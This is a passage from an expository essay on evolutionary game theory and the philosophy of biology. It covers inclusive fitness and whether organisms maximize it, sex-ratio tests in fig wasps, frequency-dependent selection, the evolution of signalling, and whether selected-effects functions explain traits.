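The fourth link is a version of the goal claim, because it goes from facts about genes to the conclusion that individuals behave optimally. The optimal strategy can be sophisticated. In one of Grafen's examples, an animal gets a payoff of 0.9 if it hides and 1.05 if it eats. If a predator is near, an eating animal has a 20 per cent chance of being killed, which reduces its expected payoff to 0.84. Hiding is therefore better when the probability that a predator is near exceeds about 71 per cent. If loud rustling in the reeds raises the probability above that level and quiet rustling doesn't, the optimal animal hides only when the rustling is loud, as if it had calculated the probabilities correctly.

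The premise of the fourth link covers every conceivable gene, even one that only a single individual carries, so it can hold only if all individuals have equal fitness. The sickle-cell population described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because its members differ in fitness even though its allele frequencies aren't changing.

The proof also needs several assumptions about behaviour:

- The effects of different actions on an individual's number of offspring add up.
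- The size of each effect depends only on the animal that acts.
- Fitness does not depend on how common each strategy is.
- All individuals face the same problems, averaged over the situations they might find themselves in.

Grafen shows what can go wrong using an example from social wasps, in which sisters are related by 3/4. A female can raise two daughters of her own or help her sister raise four instead of two. If we count daughters, she gives up 2 and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose that four daughters together have a 60 per cent chance of founding a nest, while two have only a 10 per cent chance. If we count nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so she should help. Giving every daughter the same value leads to the wrong answer because the third and fourth daughters add more to the chance of founding a nest than the first two.

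Under Grafen's assumptions, no animal's best choice depends on what others choose, so his result leaves out games like Hawk-Dove, where it does. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, treat cases without this dependence as separate decision problems that don't require the concept of Nash equilibrium. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, conclude that Grafen's result doesn't cover social interactions in any broad sense. They also object that he followed a mutant for only one generation, although they think his conclusion survives a longer analysis.

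Selection on different genes in the same animal may favour different behaviours. In humans, full sisters are related by 1/2 for most genes but by 3/4 for genes on the X chromosome. If a woman could give her sister 1.8 extra children by having one fewer herself, selection on most of her genes would oppose it (1.8 × 1/2 = 0.9, less than 1), while selection on her X-linked genes would favour it (1.8 × 3/4 = 1.35, more than 1). Grafen expects selection on the majority of genes to prevail, because complex adaptations require many genes. On that view, the organism appears to pursue the goal that selection on most of its genes favours.

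### A bonus for cooperating together

Effects on fitness often aren't additive. Two animals that hunt together may catch more or less than twice as much as one hunting alone. Okasha and Martens represent this by adding an extra payoff d when both partners cooperate. Suppose the partners are siblings, so r = 1/2, with b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1.2. Two cooperators then get 1 − 2 + 1.2 = 0.2 each. If only one partner cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 1. Two defectors get 0 each.

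If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner also cooperates with probability 1/2 + x/2. Cooperators therefore receive the extra payoff that often, and their advantage over defectors is

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x] = −0.9 + 0.6x.

This is negative for every x, so defection takes over from any starting mixture. Even in a population of cooperators, a rare defector gets 0.5 on average, because half the time its sibling also defects and it gets nothing, and half the time its sibling cooperates and it gets 1. The cooperators get 0.2, which is 0.3 less.

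The table shows how much each outcome is worth to an animal with each of three possible goals. For the third goal, an outcome's value is (1 − r) times the animal's own payoff plus r times the payoff it would get if its partner did the same thing it does.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Own payoff plus half the partner's | Half own payoff plus half own payoff if the partner acted alike |
|---|---|---|---|
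| Both cooperate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | −2 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the second goal, an animal whose partner cooperates values cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is mutual defection, even though selection eliminates mutual cooperation. The goal fails because it gives too much weight to the lost bonus. An animal that defects on a cooperator loses its own bonus of 1.2 and also deprives its partner of one, which counts as a loss of 0.6 under this goal. But the partner's loss affects selection on a gene for defecting only if the partner carries that gene too, and such a partner has already given up the bonus by defecting.

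With the third goal, defecting is better against a cooperator (0.5 against 0.2) and against a defector (0 against −0.9), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The match is exact. Against a partner that cooperates with probability x, the gain from cooperating is

r(b − c + d) + (1 − r)(xd − c) = rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x],

which is the condition for selection to favour cooperation. This is no coincidence. A rare gene's carriers meet one another with probability r and otherwise meet a random member of the population, so the third goal is simply the carriers' average payoff. Grafen first suggested it in 1979.

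The third goal also gives the right answer when cooperators have less to gain from each other. Suppose b = 5, c = 2 and d = −0.8, with r still 1/2. Selection then leads to a stable mixture with 25 per cent cooperators. An animal with the third goal is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner cooperates 25 per cent of the time, while an animal with the second goal is indifferent at about 42 per cent.

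A general version of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, correctly predicts the direction of selection even when effects aren't additive. Its B and C are average effects that biologists estimate by regression, and they can change with gene frequencies. In the first synergy example, B rises from 1.4 to 1.8 and C falls from 1.6 to 1.2 as cooperators go from rare to universal. Okasha and Martens argue that an animal's goal can't contain numbers that change this way, so redefining costs and benefits as these averages doesn't rescue the second goal. If goals could change whenever the population did, some goal would fit any outcome and the goal claim would be trivial.

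For the same reason, they assume that r stays constant, and they leave open whether their result extends to larger groups or diploid organisms. They partly agree with Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and Edward Wilson, who argued in 2013 that evolution does not generally maximize inclusive fitness or anything else. In this game, organisms at an equilibrium do appear to maximize something, but not the sum of their own payoff and r times their partner's.

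### The case for an approximation

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, adopt a position they credit to Birch. On this view, the critics are right that inclusive fitness is hard to define in a fully general model and that organisms needn't maximize it there, but biologists should still use it to organize the study of social behaviour.

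One of their arguments is that a biologist can calculate rb − c without knowing which animals carry a gene for helping. Suppose animals that neither give nor receive help have 10 offspring on average, those that help have 9, and those that receive help have 13. The cost c is then 1 and the benefit b is 3, so if the animals are siblings, rb − c is 0.5. Comparing the gene's carriers with non-carriers would require knowing which animals carry it, because many that receive help are carriers that have had no chance to help. If the biologist compared helpers with all the other animals instead, helping would seem harmful.

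The other argument is that an animal can change what it does to others but not which genes its partners carry, and its number of offspring depends partly on those genes. Levin and Grafen conclude that average offspring number is the right measure for predicting gene frequencies but can't be what an individual seems designed to maximize. They defend the maximization of inclusive fitness on practical grounds, as a working hypothesis that biologists usually can't test directly, and write that "the alternatives are worse".

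In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (Levin and Grafen, 2021), they go further and argue that the critics tested the wrong quantity. Hamilton meant to count only the effects that an animal causes, whereas the second goal in the table includes the partner's entire payoff. If the rest of the population does j, they define the inclusive fitness of an animal that does i as

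V(i, j) + r[V(j, i) − V(j, j)],

where V(i, j) is the payoff to an animal that does i when its partner does j. This is a better match for Hamilton's words, but it doesn't change the verdict on the synergy game. The new formula differs from the old one only by rV(j, j), which doesn't depend on what the animal itself does. Among cooperators, cooperating is now worth 0.2 and defecting −0.1, so the difference is still 0.3 in favour of cooperating.

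Their second assumption, that animals can inherit any probability of acting in a given way, changes the result. Suppose a mutant among cooperators defects with a small probability δ. Related mutants then rarely both defect in the same encounter, so the bonus has less effect. On average, the mutant gets δ(0.6δ − 0.3) more than the residents. A mutant that defects a tenth of the time therefore gets 0.024 less than they do, and selection removes it, as inclusive fitness predicts. But a mutant that defects more than half the time does better than the residents, and one that always defects gets 0.3 more, as before.

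With such mixtures available, every animal in a population that no mutant can invade maximizes its inclusive fitness, given what the others do. The converse is not always true. The cooperators each maximize inclusive fitness, but mutants that cooperate much less often can invade them, although mutants that cooperate slightly less often cannot. The outcome then depends on which mutations occur. If each mutation changes the probability of cooperating only slightly, a population that cooperates more than five-sixths of the time evolves towards full cooperation. If all animals are pure cooperators or pure defectors, defectors take over from any starting mixture.

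Levin and Grafen expect most deviations to be small, because most behaviour depends on circumstances and a mutant acts differently only on some occasions. They haven't shown how often this is true of real mutations. In the 2019 paper, they suggest looking for related partners that both show the same unusual behaviour at the same time. Where this happens and the effects are far from additive, inclusive fitness may give the wrong answer. They think this is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene is more likely to determine a trait.

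### When relatives live and compete together

In the synergy game, relatedness, r, was fixed. In many species, animals are related to their neighbours because offspring don't move far, and relatedness then depends on how well earlier generations reproduced. Lehmann and colleagues study this in a model with infinitely many patches, each supporting the same number of adults. Some offspring stay and others migrate, and they compete for places left by adults that have died. A mutant's invasion fitness is the average fitness of its carriers in a patch over all the generations until its local line dies out.

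A strategy is uninvadable if the descendants of any single mutant eventually die out. The question is whether such strategies are the Nash equilibria of a game between individuals with some goal. Two candidate goals are an animal's own fitness plus r times its neighbours' fitness, where r is relatedness, and the average fitness it would have if related neighbours acted as it does. Neither works in general, because a mutant that reproduces well comes to live among more copies of itself, which affects its further success. This effect depends on how its ancestors reproduced, so a goal that concerns only the animal's own present choice can't fully account for it.

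There are two important exceptions. If siblings interact and then all disperse before competing, the mutant has no effect on r, so the goal that gave the right answer in the synergy game works for any game and any strength of selection. If the population mixes completely and opponents are unrelated, r is zero and this goal is the animal's own payoff, which is enough for the Hawk-Dove game.

The second exception is weak selection, which here means that the behaviour affects fecundity or survival only slightly. A mutant then hardly changes how related neighbours are, and Lehmann and colleagues find a goal that works for every game. For patches with two adults, it is the sum of

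- (1 − λ) times [(1 − r) × my payoff + r × my payoff if my partner acted as I do], and
- λ(1 − r) times [my payoff − my partner's payoff].

The number λ measures how much of the competition for places is local. The goal can be described as a combination of selfishness, a "Kantian" concern with what would happen if everyone acted alike, and rivalry with neighbours.

The rivalry can stop help from evolving. Suppose one of the two adults dies at a time and a third of all offspring migrate. Then r is 1/2 and λ is 2/7. Among siblings that disperse before they compete, help that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring evolves if it gives the partner more than two extra. These neighbours are just as closely related, but the help must give the partner more than four, because the partner's extra offspring compete with the helper's own for the same places. So the help in the earlier example, which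 takes one offspring from the helper and gives the partner three, evolves among the siblings but not among the neighbours.

Lehmann and Rousset extend the analysis to diploid animals and to groups that contain different classes, such as queens and workers. They find that an uninvadable strategy maximizes a form of inclusive fitness for each class, however strong selection is. But this inclusive fitness belongs to the average carrier of an allele in that class, and it depends on past generations. One can assign an inclusive fitness to each individual, and treat individuals as if they maximized it independently, only when selection is weak and the population is close to an uninvadable state. Lehmann and Rousset accept weak selection as a useful approximation.

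These theorems describe a population that is already at an uninvadable state, and they don't show that it gets there. They also don't identify a unique goal, because multiplying all of a goal's values by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on what the partner does, doesn't change any best response. For example, where effects add up, the second and third goals in the synergy table always lead to the same choices. A biologist therefore could not tell from animals' equilibrium behaviour which of these goals they had, or whether they had any goal at all.

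### Goals that animals might really have

An as-if goal summarizes behaviour and doesn't imply that anything in the animal represents or pursues the goal. Lehmann and colleagues illustrate this with two animals that repeatedly invest in a common task. Each starts by investing 1, then in each later round invests 1 plus a fixed, inherited fraction θ of its partner's previous investment. Suppose an animal's payoff in each round is 1.5 times the product of the two investments minus the square of its own. In a well-mixed population, the uninvadable fraction is then one third, and both animals end up investing 1.5 per round.

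The animals only respond to the last investment, but they behave as if they had chosen θ to maximize their long-run payoff. This maximizing describes their inherited rule, not each separate investment. When its partner invests 1.5, for example, an animal would get the most in that round by investing only 1.125. A biologist who tested single actions could wrongly conclude that the animals were maximizing nothing.

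Some animals may actually compare outcomes and choose the one they prefer. The inherited strategy is then a preference, which spreads if the behaviour it produces leads to more offspring. In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found that when individuals can't observe each other's preferences, selection favours a preference with the same form as the third goal in the synergy game. They called its bearer *Homo moralis*. Its degree of morality, the weight on "what if my partner acted as I do", equals r when similar individuals meet because they are related. The weight is zero among unrelated partners who meet at random, leaving only self-interest. Lehmann and colleagues conjecture that where neighbours also compete and selection is weak, the evolved preference would include rivalry too.

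Here the goal is part of the mechanism, and the animal pursues it even when doing so no longer increases its fitness, as with the human taste for sugar.

The result may also change if animals can recognize each other's preferences, because a preference can then increase an animal's offspring by changing what others do. Suppose that in the Hawk-Dove game an animal visibly wants to fight regardless of the consequences, and its opponents choose whatever gives them the most offspring. The opponents retreat, so the animal gains 4 per contest, compared with an average of 1.5 for animals at the mixed equilibrium. As long as such animals are rare enough not to meet each other, they leave more offspring than the others, even though that is not their goal.

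## How can one tell whether a real trait matches an equilibrium?

An equilibrium depends on payoffs that biologists can rarely measure in full, and a real population may not be at an equilibrium. Biologists can test for a match by comparing a model's predicted value with the value observed in nature, measuring whether a trait does better when it is rare, or calculating whether selection would have led to the equilibrium from a plausible starting point. These tests support different readings of "it evolved to do X".

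### Hamilton's sex ratio

The best-tested predictions concern the sex ratio. Fisher argued that because the rarer sex has an advantage, a population should produce equal numbers of sons and daughters if both take the same resources to raise. In 1967 Hamilton noticed that Fisher had assumed males compete for mates across the whole population. In many small wasp species, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, and the offspring mate there before the daughters fly away. A mother's sons then compete partly with one another.

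Suppose N mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a patch. One of them produces a share s of sons, and the others produce a share t. If all daughters mate and all males are equally successful on average, the mother passes on her genes through her own daughters and through the females that mate with her sons. Per egg, these add up to

W = (1 − s) + [s/(s + (N − 1)t)] × [(1 − s) + (N − 1)(1 − t)].

The fraction is her sons' share of the males in the patch, and the last bracket is the number of females they compete for. At an equilibrium, a mother can't gain by changing s slightly when everyone uses t, so the slope of W must be zero at s = t:

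−1 − 1/N + (N − 1)(1 − t)/(Nt) = 0.

The first two terms are the cost of replacing a daughter with a son, which leaves the mother with one daughter fewer and her sons with fewer mates. The third is her sons' larger share of the matings. Solving for t gives

t = (N − 1)/2N.

The predicted share of sons is 1/4 with two mothers, 1/3 with three and 9/20 with ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of mothers grows. For example, if two mothers lay 20 eggs each, both should have 5 sons and 15 daughters. Each mother's sons then mate with 15 females, which added to her 15 daughters gives a total of 30. If only one mother changes and has one son more or one son fewer, her total falls to about 29.8. With a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

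Hamilton called this sex ratio "unbeatable". The book chapter *Evolution* notes that he also compared the mothers' problem to problems in game theory, six years before Maynard Smith and Price introduced the ESS. The formula needs a correction for wasps, because males develop from unfertilized eggs and inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. If there are always two mothers, the correction lowers the predicted share of sons from 25 to about 21 per cent.

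### The test in fig wasps

In fig wasps, one or a few females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs in its flowers and often die there. Their sons mate with the females inside the fig and chew an exit hole for them. Researchers count the dead mothers in naturally colonized figs, or cover figs with mesh bags and put in a known number of females. They then count the sons and daughters.

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports that sons typically make up about 10 per cent of offspring with one mother, 25 per cent with two and 40 per cent with four. The simple formula predicts 0, 25 and 37.5 per cent, so the fit looks very close. *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) compared 36 data sets on 25 species with a version of the formula that allows for inbreeding, and found a looser fit.

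The share of sons nearly always changed in the predicted direction as mothers were added. It fell with a second mother in only two of 33 data sets, and with a third in only one of 25. But with two mothers, the share was on average 0.015 below the prediction, and it was too low in 16 of 24 species. With three, it was on average 0.043 below, and too low in 17 of 20 species. Single mothers, by contrast, seem to produce too many sons. On average, 12 per cent of their offspring were sons, although in large broods about one male for every 24 females seems to be enough.

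When two mothers share a fig, the mismatch between the predicted and observed proportion of sons makes little difference to fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a mother who lays 210 eggs in a fig with one rival should have 45 sons, but that any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9 per cent of the maximum fitness. A shortfall of 0.015 in the proportion of sons is about three sons. By contrast, in a population that produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who produces only 10 per cent sons has 80 per cent higher fitness than the others. Selection therefore favours some bias towards daughters very strongly, but favours the exact number of sons only weakly. Fig wasp populations are large enough for even weak selection to work in a constant environment, but the best number of sons changes with the size of the rival's brood.

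The biologist Steven Orzack objects, more seriously, that most studies report averages over many figs, whereas the model predicts what each mother does. A population's average can match the prediction even if most mothers do not. The share of sons usually varies more than chance would explain. If these differences are heritable, the best strategy has not spread through the whole population, but no fig wasp study has tested whether they are.

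So the evidence supports the best-response claim only approximately. It supports the history claim even less directly, because the sex ratio can change without any response to rivals. Fig wasps lay most of their male eggs first, so when several mothers compete for flowers and each lays fewer eggs, it is mostly the number of daughters that falls. In seven of the 12 species where Greeff and Kjellberg looked for this pattern, each mother had about as many sons when a second mother was present, but fewer daughters.

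Some fig wasp species respond to rivals. In experiments on two of them, researchers put several females in a fig but let only one have offspring, for instance by cutting off the others' egg-laying organs. The fertile female produced more sons than she would have alone.

Females of one fig wasp species enter several figs and begin in each by laying mostly male eggs. Researchers moved females of a different species, which never naturally enters a second fig, into a second fig, and these females also started again with male eggs. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that the habit did not evolve for use in a second fig, even though it is useful there.

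### Can a model always be made to fit?

In the 1970s the biologist Geoffrey Parker made a similar comparison for yellow dung flies, which mate around fresh cowpats. A male's sperm displaces the sperm of earlier males, so he fertilizes more eggs the longer he mates. But each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. Parker measured these gains and found that a male spends about two and a half hours finding a female and guarding her while she lays. Given these figures, a male would fertilize the most eggs per hour by mating for about 41 minutes. Real matings averaged about 36 minutes. Because the search time depends on the number and behavior of rivals, 41 minutes is a best response only to what the other males were doing.

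The five-minute difference could count as a success or a failure for the model. A biologist who was sure that the flies mate for the best possible time could add another drawback of mating to the model and choose its size to make the prediction 36 minutes. In 1979 Gould and Lewontin criticized this kind of reasoning, arguing that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists tend to replace it with another without seriously considering that the trait may be a by-product or a result of chance.

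Maynard Smith and Parker replied that such models assume animals behave optimally, and test only a particular set of payoffs and available alternatives. This describes the method fairly, but it means that a good fit can't by itself show that the trait is a best response. A model revised to fit the data is convincing only if the revision also makes a new prediction that turns out to be right.

When Hamilton's data on fig wasps showed fewer sons than his theory predicted, he wrote that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified". Greeff and Kjellberg review about a dozen explanations that biologists have proposed since. One is that *Wolbachia*, bacteria that only mothers pass on, bias broods towards daughters. But infected and uninfected species have similar sex ratios. Another is that sons die more often before anyone can count them. In one species 23 per cent of male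 larvae die, compared with less than 7 per cent of females, but in a related species more females die. A third is that some figs contain two wasp species that researchers mistook for one, and so they overestimated the number of competing mothers. In at least one case, the data fitted the theory better after genetic tests separated the species.

Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, extended Hamilton's theory after other researchers found that some parasitoid wasps adjust their sex ratio to whether the other mothers are their sisters. The new model fits that finding, but the fit is weak evidence because the finding prompted the model. The model also predicts how the number of mothers and their kinship should jointly affect the sex ratio. These predictions are derived from inclusive fitness, so if they held across many such situations,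 they would also support the goal claim, which a match in a single trait can't do.

### Do rare types really do better?

A game model also assumes that fitness depends on how common each type is, and researchers can test this directly by measuring a type's fitness when rare and when common. Gómez-Llano, Bassar and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analytical evidence for frequency-dependent selection across the tree of life*, collected 747 such comparisons from 101 studies of 67 species. They expressed each as an effect size, the difference in fitness relative to the usual variation within the study. Negative values mean that the type did better when rare.

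The average was −0.47, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.23 to 0.52 in the analysis that accounted for how closely the species were related, so the data are compatible with rarity having no average advantage. Frequency may still matter often, because positive and negative effects partly cancel out in the average. A common warning colour, for instance, can protect its bearers better than a rare one. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, was 0.59, which is moderate.

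Rare types had a statistically significant advantage only in laboratory experiments. On average, rare types also did better in field experiments, and common types did slightly better in field observations, but neither difference was reliably different from zero. Gómez-Llano and colleagues suggest that changing conditions in the wild hide the effect. In one damselfly, for example, temperature affects the survival of the colour types before they mature, which can counteract frequency-dependent selection among the adults. But the laboratory studies may also have overestimated how general the advantage is, because researchers tend to choose species in which they expect to find it, and the largest advantages for rare types came from small studies.

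Other processes can look like an advantage of rarity. If a rare type becomes more common after a hot summer, the heat may have favoured it however common it was. A type that looks unusually rare one year, partly because researchers missed some individuals, will also probably seem to recover the next year even if nothing has changed. Gómez-Llano and colleagues therefore excluded studies that only compared a type's observed share with its expected share after a period of selection. Experiments that set the shares themselves and keep other conditions the same avoid both problems, but their results may not hold in the wild.

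Even strong evidence that a type does better when it is rare doesn't show that the population is at an equilibrium. Hawks do better the rarer they are, and this is true whether they currently make up 10, 25 or 60 per cent of the population. To support the best-response claim, researchers would also have to show that the types have equal fitness at their natural frequencies, and that no other available type would do better. To support the history claim, they would need evidence that the same advantage existed in the past.

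### Could evolution have reached it?

Even if all this evidence showed that a trait was an ESS, it might still be unclear how the population got there. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists often confuse why a trait persists with how it evolved. They criticize the practice of writing down a game, finding its ESS and treating that as the likely result of evolution. The practice is attractive because it seems to require no assumptions about mutation, chance or population structure. Maynard Smith himself warned against relying on it in games with no ESS or with several.

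The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest communication game. One animal sees whether an eagle or a snake is near and makes one of two calls. A second animal hears the call and either takes cover or climbs a tree. Both get a payoff of 1 if the second animal responds correctly to the danger, and 0 otherwise. The only ESSs are the two codes in which each danger has its own call and the listener always responds correctly. Such a code may not evolve, even though the animals have the same interests.

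If eagles and snakes are equally common, nearly every starting population evolves to one of the codes under the replicator equation. The partners get equal payoffs, so the average payoff rises, as in the earlier hunting game, and the population can't cycle. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that all equilibria other than the codes are unstable.

But suppose that 90 per cent of the dangers are eagles. If callers choose their calls at random, a listener that ignores them and always takes cover is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that obeys them is right only half the time. Listening spreads only if enough callers already use a code, and some populations never develop one. Adding a little mutation prevents this outcome if the more common danger accounts for less than about 78 per cent of cases. If its share is much higher, mutation at equal rates in callers and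 listeners does not prevent it.

With three equally likely dangers, three calls and three responses, some populations get stuck with a partial code. For example, callers may use call 1 for both the first and second dangers, and calls 2 and 3 for the third. Listeners then respond correctly two-thirds of the time. A caller that used call 3 for the second danger would mislead its listeners, who associate it with the third. A listener that made the same change alone would misunderstand the existing callers, so both sides would have to change together. In Zollman's simulations, 4.7 per cent of starting populations ended with partial codes and the rest with perfect ones. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, showed that such outcomes have a positive probability.

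Partial codes are not ESSs, so someone looking only for ESSs would miss them. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but later said "I was wrong." The failure is modest, though, and depends on the details of the model. When simulations of the three-danger game included mutation at a rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent, every population reached a nearly perfect code.

### Chicks that beg

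The problem is worse when the animals' interests differ. In Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, a chick knows whether it is needy or healthy, but its parent doesn't. The chick can beg, which lowers its own payoff by c. The parent can give it food, which lowers the parent's own payoff by d. The food adds a to a needy chick's payoff and a smaller amount b to a healthy chick's. Each animal's total payoff is its own plus k times the other's, where k is their relatedness.

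Suppose a needy chick gains a = 0.8 from being fed, a healthy chick gains b = 0.5, and the parent loses d = 0.3. Parent and chick each weight the other's gains and losses by k = 1/2. Feeding a needy chick is then worth ka = 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.3 it loses, but feeding a healthy one is worth only kb = 0.25. A healthy chick still benefits from being fed, because it gains 0.5 and its parent's loss counts for only kd = 0.15. Its net benefit is 0.35, while a needy chick's is 0.65. Begging can therefore be honest only if it lowers a chick's fitness by more than 0.35, so that healthy chicks don't beg, and by less than 0.65, so that needy ones do. This is an example of Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, the idea that signals stay honest because sending them lowers the sender's fitness.

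Honest begging is then an ESS, but a wasteful one. If half of all chicks are needy and begging lowers a chick's own payoff by 0.35, a parent's total payoff, including its share in the chick's, is about 1.14, and a chick's is 1. If no chick begged and parents fed every chick, the payoffs would be 1.2 and 1.35. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), the biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that honest signals can be so wasteful that both sides would be better off without them.

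Silence, in which chicks don't beg and parents treat them all alike, is also an equilibrium. A third, mixed equilibrium is possible when begging reduces a chick's fitness too little to deter all healthy chicks from begging. Suppose begging reduces fitness by 0.1 and one chick in five is needy. At the mixed equilibrium, all needy chicks and half of the healthy ones beg, and parents respond to two in every seven chicks that beg. Begging still carries some information, because a third of the chicks that beg are needy, compared with a fifth of all chicks. As in other games between two populations, the replicator equation makes nearby populations cycle around this mixture without settling on it.

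Huttegger and Zollman report that in some versions of the game fewer than 20 per cent of random starting populations reached honest begging, although it was the only ESS. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated evolution from 1,000 starting states in each of 1,000 games with random payoffs. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations evolved honest begging. It was more likely to evolve when signalling reduced the chick's fitness less. They then let chicks choose between a signal that reduced fitness a lot and one that reduced it little, so that honest begging, the mixed outcome and silence were all possible in the same game. In the vast majority of these games, more starting states led to the mixed outcome than to honest begging. Kane and Zollman expect the mixed outcome to be far more common than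 silence too.

| Outcome | What chicks do | Basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | only needy chicks beg, using the expensive signal | usually small, larger if the signal is cheap |
| Silent | no chick begs | present in every game, but generally smaller than the mixed one |
| Mixed | needy chicks and some healthy ones beg, using the cheap signal | usually the largest, unless begging costs almost nothing |

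These basins do not directly give the probability that a real species evolved honest begging. Kane and Zollman drew both the starting populations and the costs at random, but the ancestors of begging chicks presumably did not beg, so they would have started close to silence. The result also depends on the rule by which strategies change. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, simulated animals that learned by trial and error often settled on giving food without any signal.

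The simulations are mainly relevant to the claim about evolutionary history. An ESS analysis can explain why honest begging would persist, but the claim that it evolved because it informed parents also requires that selection favoured it on the way to equilibrium. Huttegger and Zollman argue that a model that makes a behaviour stable only by making it hard to evolve probably explains its stability wrongly. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* supports this doubt by showing that, in a broader class of models, honest signals can be harmless or even beneficial to the signaller at equilibrium. Field studies have also often found that signals do the signaller little harm. To find out whether a species is at the mixed equilibrium, researchers could look for healthy chicks that sometimes beg and parents that sometimes ignore begging.

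## Does a trait's function explain its presence when fitness depends on other organisms?

Knowing a trait's complete history would not settle what its function explains. The selected-effects theory defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. Supporters consider it a great advantage of the theory that a trait's function also explains why the trait exists. In 2022 Christie and colleagues argued that it often doesn't, because many traits gain or lose fitness as they spread. Their article appeared with eight commentaries, and Matthewson and Lean (2022) introduce the exchange in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns* as significant for naturalistic philosophy in general. Whether functions explain anything matters a great deal to philosophers who use them to decide what counts as a disease or what a signal means.

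### A definition in four clauses

Christie and colleagues compared the best-known versions of the theory and combined them into one definition. Take a population in which some organisms have a trait that they inherited from ancestors with the same trait. An effect F is the trait's function if and only if:

1. Some ancestral populations also contained alternatives to the trait.
2. The trait made some ancestors more likely to produce F than organisms with the alternatives were.
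3. Producing F gave some of those ancestors more offspring than they would have had with an alternative that was present at the time.
4. Selection for the trait, due to the fitness its bearers gained by producing F more often, has influenced how common the trait is today.

Some earlier versions were about why a particular individual has its trait. Christie and colleagues mention a male fairy wren they call Walter, but their definition is about blue heads in Walter's population, because biologists' explanations are usually about populations.

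The first example comes from the philosopher Justin Garson, who says that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies. Suppose that zebras reproduce by cloning and that flies prefer plain hides and never change. A striped mutant gets fewer bites and leaves more offspring, and its descendants eventually replace the plain zebras. All four clauses of the definition hold, and a biologist would also explain the stripes by saying that they deter flies.

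Now suppose the flies evolve too. Each fly specializes in striped or plain animals, and specialists in the more common pattern find more to eat. If most animals are plain, most flies will specialize in plain ones, and striped zebras will escape bites because they look unusual. If striped animals became the majority, flies would specialize in them and stripes would attract bites. The four clauses still hold, so the function of stripes is still to deter flies. But in this case zebras have stripes because stripes were rare, and stating the function leaves that out.

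If the flies feed only on zebras, the proportions of types in the two populations may never settle. In a simple model, striped zebras do better than plain ones when less than half of the flies specialize in stripes, and those specialists do better than other flies when more than half of the zebras are striped. Under the replicator equation, the shares of striped zebras and stripe specialists then cycle, and stripes attract extra bites half the time. Christie and colleagues think it is clearly wrong to explain the share of striped zebras by an effect that stripes have only half the time. They don't claim that real zebras evolved this way, only that many hosts and parasites do.

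### Red-headed and black-headed finches

The main example from nature is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches produce more testosterone and stress hormones than black-headed ones, and drive them away from nest holes. But when red-heads are common, they often compete with each other, which leaves them less time and energy for their young. Black-heads fight less and raise more successful broods. In the wild there are about three black-heads to every red-head, the same ratio as Doves to Hawks in the earlier example.

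By the four clauses, the function of the red-heads' hormone levels is to defeat rivals for nest holes, and the function of the black-heads' is to save resources for their young. Christie and colleagues don't object to these functions as such, but they argue that the red-heads' function doesn't explain why a quarter of the finches are red-headed, or why red-heads haven't replaced black-heads altogether. An explanation of either fact has to mention that each type does better when it is rare.

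A supporter of the theory could answer that the function only explains why there are any red-heads. But Christie and colleagues think it explains even this poorly. They cite a model by Hanna Kokko and colleagues in which red-heads raise too few young to keep the population going, so their numbers would collapse without the black-heads.

In some cases, the red-heads' aggression may even have no function. If red-heads colonize a new area with plenty of nest holes, and a few black-heads arrive once the holes have filled up, the share of red-heads then falls from nearly 100 per cent to 25 per cent. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks get −5 and Doves 0.2 when 90 per cent of the population are Hawks, and Hawks continue to do worse than Doves until the population reaches equilibrium. Christie and colleagues conclude that the third clause fails, because red-heads never had more offspring than black-heads.

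Read literally, the third clause is satisfied, because it requires only that some ancestors benefited, and a red-head that happened to meet only black-heads would have had more offspring than it would have had as a black-head. The fourth clause fails because selection was against red-heads throughout. The finches end up in exactly the same state as a population that started with few red-heads, but on this definition the aggression has a function only in the population that started with few. The same problem arises in a milder form whenever a population overshoots its equilibrium by chance and then returns to it.

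### Hedging against bad years

Millikan's version of the theory might help. It defines a trait's "Normal" conditions as those in which the trait performed its function in the past. Most sperm never meet an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function, because the presence of an egg is one of their Normal conditions. Perhaps one can likewise ignore the occasions when stripes attracted flies or red-heads fought one another.

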